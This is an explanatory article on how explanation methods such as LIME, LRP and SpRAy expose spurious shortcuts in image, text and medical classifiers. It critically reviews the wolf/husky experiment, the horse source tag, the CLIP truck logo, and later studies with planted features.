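The first layers of an image network respond to small local patterns such as edges and patches of colour. These features easily capture a stretch of white ground, but they are poorly suited to recognising an animal that may stand anywhere, in any pose. Each photograph also yields thousands of them, so a logistic regression can separate 20 examples in many different ways, and relying on snow was probably the easiest.

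The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers do not report the classifier's accuracy on these photographs or how many showed a wolf without snow or a husky with it. If pale sand had the same effect as snow, then the classifier was detecting brightness near the bottom of the picture rather than snow specifically.

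### Twenty-seven participants

The experiment used 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labelled "husky", and a husky in the snow, which it labelled "wolf". The participants said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. The explanation for the misclassified husky highlighted mostly patches of snow.

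Three evaluators independently judged whether each participant's answers named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using, and the majority verdict counted. Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 participants had named such a feature, and afterwards 25 had. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that participants were much more certain afterwards that snow was the deciding factor.

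The evidence that trust fell is weaker than the evidence that more people mentioned snow. Only the totals are public, so we don't know how many people changed their minds in each direction. The fall in trust could mean that seven people stopped trusting the classifier and nobody started, or at the other extreme that ten stopped and three started. If each change of mind were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to none would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ten to three about 9% of the time. For mentions of snow, the possible splits run from 13 to none up to 15 to two, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is at most 0.24%. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the rise in mentions of snow, but whether it could explain the fall in trust depends on individual answers that were not published.

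Most participants also distrusted the classifier from the start. By the published counts, the share who did not trust it rose from 63% to 89%, a measure Guestrin (2022) charts in slides for a Stanford machine-learning course. Ribeiro and colleagues call the initial level of trust "somewhat low" and attribute it to the participants having seen only ten examples.

### What else could explain the change

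Something other than the explanations may have caused part of the change. Everyone saw the photographs first without explanations and then with them, and there was no control group. A second look at the same ten pictures gave people another chance to spot the pattern, and being asked the same question again may have suggested that their first answer was wrong. Comparing their answers with those of a control group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, or with patches highlighted at random, would have measured what LIME contributed.

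A second look at the photographs could have helped participants a good deal, because snow predicted all ten outputs and the two errors were the two animals on the "wrong" background. Twelve people worked this out without an explanation. A developer whose classifier uses an unnoticed shortcut usually has less evidence, since held-out photographs from the same source may contain few or no exceptions. If all ten pictures had shown wolves with snow and huskies without it, fewer participants might have guessed the snow beforehand, and the explanations might have made a larger difference. The design could therefore have either exaggerated or understated the benefit of the explanations.

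The experiment also included no sound classifier, so a participant who distrusted every model would have been right every time. We therefore can't tell from the results whether LIME helps people separate good classifiers from bad ones or just makes them more suspicious. An explanation of a sound wolf classifier might also include a few patches of background, and some participants might have rejected the classifier for that reason.

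Planting the flaw was useful because the evaluators knew which answer was correct. But Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the flaw from how they had chosen the training photographs and from the outputs on the other 60 photographs, so they did not need LIME to find it. Anyone who sorted those outputs by background could have found the same pattern. Snow is also an unusually easy flaw to show with superpixels, since it covers large patches that a viewer can name at a glance.

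Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but conclude that the experiment shows that explanations help people understand classifiers and know when not to trust them. They call for further experiments, particularly with real services based on machine learning. Other researchers later ran a larger study with husky and wolf images.

### Rebuilding the classifier

Deliberately biasing the training photographs does not fully determine what a classifier learns from them. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Utrecht University, describes an attempt to rebuild the experiment with 15 photographs of each animal, 10 for training and 5 for testing. Every wolf photograph had snow in the lower half, and no husky photograph did. The logistic regression worked directly on the colour values of the pixels rather than on features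 from Inception. It classified 70% of the test photographs correctly. Because these had the same bias as the training set, a classifier that simply detected snow in the lower half would have scored 100%, so this one had learned a less exact pattern related to snow.

For a wolf in the snow, the patches LIME highlighted included snow in the lower half of the image, but also the wolf's brown leg. Van Busschbach checked the training photographs and found that most of the wolves, all of them brown, had part of their body in that spot. For a husky in the snow that the classifier labelled "wolf", LIME highlighted snow and a white patch at the upper left. Changing the random seed or hiding patches with black instead of grey changed the highlighted patches slightly, but the emphasis on snow remained recognisable.

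In a picture of a husky without snow, LIME gave every patch a weight of zero. LIME can hide parts of a picture but cannot add snow, so the classifier labeled every altered copy a husky and the surrogate had no differences to fit. This happened partly because van Busschbach recorded only the predicted class for each copy. Probabilities would have varied a little, but they would not have solved the underlying problem. If a classifier outputs "husky" because there is no snow, no patch in the picture corresponds to that absence.

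Sokol and Flach (2020) raise a different objection in *LIMEtree*. They say that LIME's average-colour filling, which leaves snow looking like snow, casts doubt on the importance of the snow in the 2016 explanation. To show how much the filling matters, they took a husky photograph that the Inception v3 network classified as "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid everything except the highest-ranked patch using average colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black, it fell to 9% and the top class became "Siberian husky".

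Sokol and Flach's results show that filling hidden regions with their average colours can leave a lot of information in a picture. But this would make LIME give snow too little weight, because hiding the snow would barely change the score. They also tested the complete Inception v3 network rather than a logistic regression trained on rigged photographs. Their objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that the 2016 classifier used snow, which the outputs on the 60 photographs separately support. It matters more to someone searching for an unknown shortcut, who might miss the snow because LIME gave it too little weight.

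### How the story changed

Ribeiro and colleagues state that they trained "this bad classifier intentionally", yet the experiment is often retold as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network told wolves from dogs by snow and grass because it had simply "learned incorrectly". The essay corrects him with a quotation from the paper. It is mainly about an older story of a military network that supposedly learned to recognise the weather or the time of day instead of tanks. After comparing versions of that story going back decades, the essay concludes that it probably never happened. The wolf classifier did exist, but its story is changing in a similar way as people retell it.

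An article from the consulting company Capgemini gives a version without wolves and cites no source. Data scientists spend weeks training a model to identify dog breeds and reach 98% accuracy, but are "baffled" when it labels poodles, dalmatians and bulldogs as huskies. An explanation method reveals that the model has been using the snow and trees in the background. *Explainable AI* (2025), a teaching sheet from FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg, also puts the huskies in the snow, but presents the case as a hypothetical.

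Academic papers usually report correctly which animal appeared with snow, but omit the purpose of the experiment. Risser, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases*, warn that a development team may be unaware of a bias until its application is in use, and give the wolf classifier as a typical example. They describe it as a neural network with "reasonable accuracy". *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) likewise attributes the use of snow to "the trained network".

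Some of the confusion comes from the researchers' own accounts. The 2016 paper calls the classifier "the neural network" when discussing the participants' guesses. Singh's lecture slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, introduce the classifier with the line "Only 1 mistake!" and later call it a "great snow detector" under the heading "Neural Network Explanations". Neither the slides nor UC Irvine's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a report on one of Singh's talks, mentions that the flaw was deliberate. The report says that a student built the classifier in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first".

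The difference matters because the real experiment, unlike the accidental version, is not evidence that ordinary training produced the shortcut unintentionally or that an explanation revealed a flaw nobody knew about. The experiment is also weak evidence about deep networks in general, because the part that learned from the wolves and huskies was a linear model with 20 examples. Complete networks may well use backgrounds too, but showing that requires testing them.

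### The newsgroup classifiers

The newsgroup classifier in the same paper used header words and posters' names, a shortcut that nobody had planted. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other texts. In an earlier study by other researchers, participants did not notice the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

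To measure the harm done by the misleading features, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They compared two support vector machines, a standard type of classifier. They trained one on the original messages and the other on messages from which they had removed many of those features by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
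|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier, which did only a little better on the web pages than the 50% expected from guessing. The original version's accuracy fell by nearly 37 percentage points. The misleading features do not explain the whole drop, because the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points and web pages differ from newsgroup messages in other ways.

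The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with at most six words per explanation and six messages per person. In a talk in November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 89% of users identified the more trustworthy model. This experiment avoids one weakness of the wolf test, because general suspicion would not have helped the workers choose the better of two classifiers.

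The researchers also tested a "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. People who saw its explanations tended to choose correctly too, though LIME did better. Words like "Posting" and "Host" probably made the flaw obvious in almost any list of influential words.

The choice of messages mattered too. Ribeiro and colleagues call their selection method submodular pick. It starts from a table of weights, in which $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of message $i$. A word is important overall if it has large weights across many messages, and a set of messages $V$ scores well if its explanations include many important words:

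$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : |W_{ij}| > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

The procedure repeatedly adds the message that raises $c(V)$ the most. A word counts only once, so a second message with the same explanation adds nothing. The procedure does not check every possible set of messages, but its score is always at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible. Workers who saw these messages identified the better classifier more often than those who saw random ones. The method could not be applied directly to the wolf photographs, because superpixels in different photographs do not match up as words do, and the researchers left selection for images to future work.

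### Removing words

In another experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse newsgroup classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more workers then cleaned each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. None of the workers saw the web pages on which the researchers tested the classifiers.

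Accuracy on the web pages improved. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. When submodular pick chose the messages, workers removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 when the messages were chosen at random, and the resulting classifiers were better. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

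The word-removal experiment is stronger evidence than the wolf experiment that explanations can be useful, because it measured performance on new data rather than opinions about a model. But it compared two ways of choosing messages, and both groups saw LIME explanations. Without them, workers might have removed many of the same words from a plain list of the most frequent ones. Words are also unusually easy to remove from training data, which prevents the new classifier from learning to use them. A developer cannot remove snow from a collection of photographs by deleting an entry from a list.

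### Recall on models with known features

None of these experiments with people directly measured whether LIME's explanations were faithful. To test that, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers simple enough to read, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, so that they could compare each explanation with the words the model had actually used. The classifiers sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, with 1,600 reviews for training and 400 for testing in each collection. Both were restricted so that at most ten words affected any one prediction, and each LIME explanation listed ten words. LIME's average recall, the share of the words used by the model that also appeared in the explanation, was above 90% for both models and both collections.

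Recall penalizes an explanation only for the words it misses. If a model used four words of a review and the explanation listed those four plus six others, recall would be 100%, although more than half of the list would be wrong. The conditions also suited LIME, because words can be removed from a review without replacing them, each word is a natural unit, and a logistic regression is already close to the linear form of the surrogate. The photographs in the wolf experiment offered neither of the first two advantages, so a recall of 90% on reviews does not estimate how often LIME would find the snow.

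The researchers also simulated a user choosing between a better and a worse classifier. They added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared equally often in both. They then trained pairs of random forests, which combine many decision trees, until the two had nearly the same validation accuracy but differed in test accuracy by at least five percentage points. The simulated user looked at some explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method.

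The simulated user recognised every artificial word it saw as meaningless, but real people have to judge for themselves whether a feature is meaningful. In the wolf experiment, two of the 27 participants still did not mention the snow after the explanations had highlighted it.

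## Spurious features found in models nobody had rigged

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the wolf classifier's training photographs so that it would rely on snow. Explanation methods have also exposed shortcuts that nobody introduced on purpose. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Researchers had used the 2007 edition, which has 9,963 photographs, as a benchmark for almost a decade.

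### The source tag on the horse photographs

One of the two classifiers was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC. The other was an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, which computes statistics about small patches of a picture and passes them to a linear model. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, a measure of how consistently a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above those without. The network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5%.

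In the LRP heatmaps, the network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a small copyright notice from a website of horse pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The researchers also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse" only when they pasted the tag into the corner. Across the test photographs, the Fisher vector classifier, unlike the network, also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without.

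The tag appears in only a fifth of the horse photographs, so it can't account for a score of 80% by itself. Many of the others came from jumping competitions, and the heatmaps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier also used the hurdles. For boats, it relied on the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Comparing groups of photographs is not enough to show which features a classifier uses. Both classifiers recognised horses more often when a hurdle was present, but photographs with hurdles also usually show the horse from the front in mid-jump. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, so the researchers concluded that the network did not use the hurdles. This conclusion rests on the heatmaps, whereas they tested the tag by editing it.

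Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why only one of the classifiers used the tag. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for different areas of the picture, so its linear model can easily give a large weight to whatever tends to appear in one corner. The network had already learned from ImageNet what horses and similar animals look like, so it depended less on the small PASCAL VOC dataset.

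The tag later misled a different kind of model. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained an anomaly detector to treat ordinary ImageNet pictures as normal and horses as anomalies. In some photographs, the tag had high anomaly scores and the horse had low ones. The detector produces a coarse map in which each cell depends on a limited area of the picture, then adds up the cells to get the anomaly score, so these scores did not have to be reconstructed after training. The map therefore shows where the score came from, but not what in that area caused it. The evidence for the tag consists only of these maps, with no test of whether removing the tag changes the score.

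### Finding shortcuts by clustering heatmaps

Someone has to look at a heatmap to notice a tag in the corner, and nobody can look at thousands of them carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
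3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Find groups with many links inside them and few links between them, and show these groups to a person.

The third and fourth steps use a method called spectral clustering. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmap $i$ is among the nearest neighbours of heatmap $j$ or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With $W$ as the table of these values and $D$ as a diagonal table of each heatmap's number of links, the method computes

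$$L = D - W, \qquad v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

If each heatmap $i$ is given a number $v_i$, the sum $v^\top L v$ is zero only when linked heatmaps have the same number. If chains of links connect all the heatmaps, they must all share one number. If there are three separate groups, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has exactly three zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so these eigenvalues are close to zero instead, and the number of them before a sudden jump to larger values indicates how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes with different numbers of photographs.

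SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One consisted of horses with riders and another of hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two contained the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The network's horse heatmaps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, because it covers very few pixels and the photographs grouped by colour and composition.

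### The aeroplane padding

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two classifiers. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" showed unusually large jumps, and one small group of heatmaps had high scores along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The edges came from how the researchers had prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this produces smooth blue bands above and below the original picture.

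To test whether the bands mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edge, cropping it, or filling the space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On photographs of aeroplanes, all five lowered the average "aeroplane" score, sky blue the least and noise the most. The large drop for noise may be partly because such borders are strange. The results for pictures without aeroplanes are more convincing. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised their "aeroplane" score, and bands at the top and bottom raised it more than bands at the sides.

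The network had therefore learned to treat smooth borders as evidence of an aeroplane, but Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it does not mainly depend on them to recognise aeroplanes. Its heatmaps for aeroplanes generally concentrated on the aircraft. The padding tests measured average changes in the score, so they do not show how many photographs would change class.

SpRAy still leaves a person to decide what each group means and whether it is a problem. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, automate more of this by comparing heatmaps from three models. The first is the classifier under examination. The second predicts a suspected attribute, such as the background in bird photographs. The third is a reference classifier trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. For each picture, they divide all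 three heatmaps into a grid and rank the cells. They then calculate

$$\rho_{\text{sc}}(x) = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big),$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings from the three models in that order, and $r_{u|w}$ is what remains of $u$ after subtracting the part that $w$ predicts. A high value means that the classifier and the attribute model emphasise the same areas for reasons the reference model does not share. Clustering the areas responsible for this agreement can reveal several shortcut patterns in one dataset.

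When Achara and colleagues masked the areas their method had linked to the intended task, accuracy fell substantially. Weakening the shortcut areas inside the network while strengthening the task areas generally narrowed performance differences between groups of pictures. But their method requires somebody to name and label the attribute in advance, so it could have located the source tag only if someone already suspected it.

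### Shortcuts inherited from models trained without labels

Many developers no longer train an image classifier from scratch. They start with a foundation model, which has learned from a huge dataset to turn any picture into a list of numbers called a representation, and train a small classifier on those numbers. A shortcut in the representation could therefore affect many classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in several models trained without class labels. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study. The numbers that follow are from the 2024 preprint.

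One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP adapted to medical images. CLIP learns by matching pictures with their captions. Since PubMedCLIP has no classes of its own, the researchers explained its judgement of how similar two scans are. This similarity is the sum of products $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of scan $x$. They used a method called BiLRP, which applies LRP to each of these numbers in both scans and multiplies the results:

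$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big).$$

The method scores each pairing of an area in one scan with an area in the other. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID patients, the highest scores were between pieces of text printed on the scans, not between areas of the lungs.

The researchers then trained a COVID classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation. They combined two collections of scans, as some developers had done early in the pandemic when COVID scans were scarce. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contributed only scans without COVID. The other, a GitHub collection gathered from many sources, had 342 positive and 193 negative scans. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, was 88.6%. It classified all the NIH scans in the test set correctly but labeled 40% of the negative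 GitHub scans as COVID.

The classifier got 10 of only 25 scans wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 21% to 61%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the errors to text and other marks. Heatmaps for the COVID classifier showed that marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID. Nearly all the negative training scans came from the NIH, and the negative GitHub scans had different marks. This fits the pattern of errors, but the two collections also differ in other ways, such as hospitals and equipment. Erasing the text from the scans and rerunning the classifier would distinguish between these explanations. Someone who knew where each scan came from could have found the weakness without a heatmap by splitting the results by source.

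The evidence about text is stronger for the original CLIP model, because the researchers altered the test photographs. They trained a classifier on CLIP's representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck. BiLRP highlighted a logo in the corner of some garbage truck photographs, which earlier work had identified as a shortcut in ordinary classifiers. When the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. About 43 of the 78 errors were other trucks labelled "garbage truck", as expected if the classifier relied on the logo. The same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network by 0.6 percentage points, and that of two other models trained without labels by at most 0.3.

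To repair the model, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps (pattern maps like those Grad-CAM uses) in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy with logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

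Removing five or ten maps eliminated nearly all the damage from the logo without making the classifier worse on the original photographs. With 20 removed, the logo still made no difference, but the classifier became worse at recognising trucks. Reading text is useful for many other tasks, so a repair that helps with trucks could harm another classifier built on the same model. The published repairs cover the trucks and an industrial inspection task, but not the COVID classifier.

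In the inspection task, a simple model detected manufacturing defects by measuring how far a picture was from pictures of sound products. LRP attributed part of its scores to very fine detail spread across the background. When the researchers shrank the photographs with different software that smooths out such detail, the share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new pictures were arguably better. Blurring the model's input restored most of the lost performance. Like the sepia tint that LIME cannot represent, this shortcut does not correspond to any one patch, and an ordinary heatmap would have shown only some unexplained scores in the background.

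The evidence for another of their findings is weaker. For photographs of fish, the heatmaps of three models trained without labels highlighted the people holding the fish. After the researchers balanced the classes, the accuracy of one of these models, SimCLR, fell from 82.2% on all the photographs to 78.6% on those with people. But it was only 78.4% on those without people, so the drop does not show that people in particular caused the errors. Another model, Barlow Twins, showed a clearer difference, with 75.6% accuracy on photographs with people and 81.1% on those without.

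### Brain scans and silent recordings

In medical classifiers, a feature that looks like an artefact may carry real information about the disease. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied research networks that distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. Before training, researchers commonly use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain. The team suspected in advance that the sharp outline this leaves might become a shortcut, and LRP heatmaps did concentrate on the edge of the brain.

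They then turned the scans into pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on the results. Average accuracy was 81.6% on ordinary skull-stripped scans and between 78.1% and 81.6% on the black-and-white versions, depending on the brightness threshold. It was 71.1% on scans with the skull left in.

These results show that brain shape is enough to reach about 80%. They do not quite establish that the original network used only shape, because each version of the scans had its own network, and a network trained without one feature can learn to use another. The heatmaps of the skull-stripped networks correlated moderately with those of the original (0.51 to 0.58), which gives the explanation some support. Running the original network on altered scans would have been a more direct test.

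It is also debatable whether the feature is spurious. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its outline contains a sign of illness. Tinauer and colleagues object that the preparation software makes the network rely more on this sign and less on finer changes in the tissue. That might not matter to a doctor who wants any reliable sign of the disease, but it would matter to a researcher looking for early changes that brain volume does not reveal.

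Researchers found some medical shortcuts without heatmaps. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper about clinical speech recordings, describes an earlier study in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings alone. It must have used something like background noise or the microphone. In another study, covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not reduce the performance of some COVID classifiers. Both tests remove the part of the input that should matter and check whether the classifier still works. They reveal that a shortcut exists but not what it is, so a heatmap could still help identify it.

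Researchers can also search the data for spurious features before training a classifier. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each field in encrypted network traffic predicted the label in 19 public datasets. They prefer this approach because explanations depend on the model and the explanation method. A classifier may not use a field that predicts the label, so they also mask or transform the suspected fields and measure the change in performance.

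### The cases nobody reports

The source tag, the padding and the truck logo are good evidence that explanation methods can find real shortcuts, because changing the input confirmed them. These cases can't be used to estimate how often the methods succeed, because researchers publish a case when a heatmap looks strange and the strangeness turns out to matter. A shortcut usually goes unreported if the classifier's heatmaps look normal. The aeroplane padding is a rare exception, a miss that became known because the same team examined the same heatmaps in a second way.

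False alarms are just as hard to count. If a researcher sees high scores in the corner of a photograph, edits the corner and finds that the prediction stays the same, they are unlikely to publish the result. If they skip the edit, they may report a shortcut that does not exist. Measuring either kind of error requires models whose flaws are known beforehand.

A large study of chest X-rays does show how little a normal-looking heatmap can mean. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH data and tested them there, at Stanford Hospital in California and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present. For each heatmap they calculated

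$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}},$$

which is 1 if the scores are spread evenly over the picture and higher if they concentrate on the chest.

Between 47% and 64% of the findings reported by one of the networks, a DenseNet, were wrong, depending on the site. But fewer than 3% of all its reported findings had a Grad-CAM heatmap with $E$ below 1, so a doctor who checked only whether the heatmap lay on the chest would have accepted almost every error.

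The researchers also tested whether correct findings tended to have higher values of $E$. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the DenseNet it was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, scoring between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding $E$ to a detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than 0.011.

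$E$ is a crude measure of plausibility. A mark printed over the lungs would count as in the right place, and many of the errors probably had nothing to do with shortcuts. An expert studying the heatmaps might also notice things that $E$ leaves out. The relation between $E$ and correctness also reversed between datasets. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, while in Hanoi such findings were more often right. Using the heatmaps therefore made the detector fitted to the NIH data worse in Hanoi.

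## Experiments with planted spurious features

Researchers can count an explanation method's misses and false alarms if they plant the spurious feature themselves. They change the training data so that a feature, such as a mark in the corner of the picture, is associated with one class, then train a classifier and check whether its explanations point to the mark. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with snow, but they tested only one method on one classifier and had no classifier that ignored the snow for comparison. Later experiments compare many methods and include classifiers that ignore the planted feature.

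### Why planting gives a known answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth" for an explanation: the relationships that hold in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model should use them. Someone looking for shortcuts needs the second kind. For example, if a wolf classifier relies on snow, a heatmap that highlights the snow is correct.

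With ordinary photographs, it is hard to establish which features a classifier uses, because whatever replaces a removed feature may itself affect the output. Many researchers instead delete whatever an explanation ranks highest and see how far the score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this test goes wrong. A network was 100% confident that a piece of program code had a security flaw. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by plain gradients lowered its confidence to 27.67%, and doing the same with Integrated Gradients lowered it to 27.61%, although the two methods had picked quite different words. Deleting a random 20% lowered it to 11.87%, so the test rated a random choice of words above both methods.

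When researchers plant a feature, they know what they added and where, and they can produce every test picture with and without it. But the model may not use the feature. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) used 40 datasets of measurements over time, such as heartbeats or a robot's movements. In each dataset, they added a spike at the start of every training sequence in one class. Only 24 of the resulting networks clearly did worse on test data without the spike. Researchers therefore need to confirm that a model relies on the planted feature before they use it to judge any explanation.

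### A background found, wrong labels missed

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using photographs in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To confirm that the network used the background, they showed it skies and bamboo forests without animals. It assigned 97% of them to the class paired with that background in training.

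They then tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They scored each match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, with LIME at 0.59, while random noise scored almost zero. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

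All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a more lenient standard, for which the researchers weighted the ideal heatmap by the attribution for the same background without an animal. High scores therefore show mainly that adding the animal did not change the heatmap much. VarGrad scored highest, although it was one of the two methods that had scored below 0.08 in the stricter comparison. The stricter comparison is better evidence that most of the methods highlighted the background.

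The methods did much worse at revealing mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training photographs and trained a network on them. They then compared its heatmaps for the mislabelled photographs with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly have noticed the error from the heatmap. This is not very surprising, because a network that has learned to call a particular bird a dog may still base that answer on the bird, and the heatmap will then look sensible.

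The same study tested networks after resetting some of the trained weights to random starting values. Methods that alter the backward pass so that positive signals accumulate gave the same heatmaps regardless of the weights in the later layers. This test grew out of the "sanity checks" that Adebayo and other co-authors published in 2018. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) describe the earlier finding that some heatmaps stay similar even after researchers randomise the network's weights or shuffle the labels. Such heatmaps cannot reveal a shortcut, even if they look reasonable, because they barely depend on what the network has learned.

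### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

The bird and dog scores include no comparison with heatmaps from a network that ignored the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a comparison of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag printed by the hospital.

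The experiments used three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers planted a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" appeared on the images of children before puberty. The researchers trained five networks for each condition.

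To decide which networks relied on a planted feature, they defined a spurious score:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \,\big].$$

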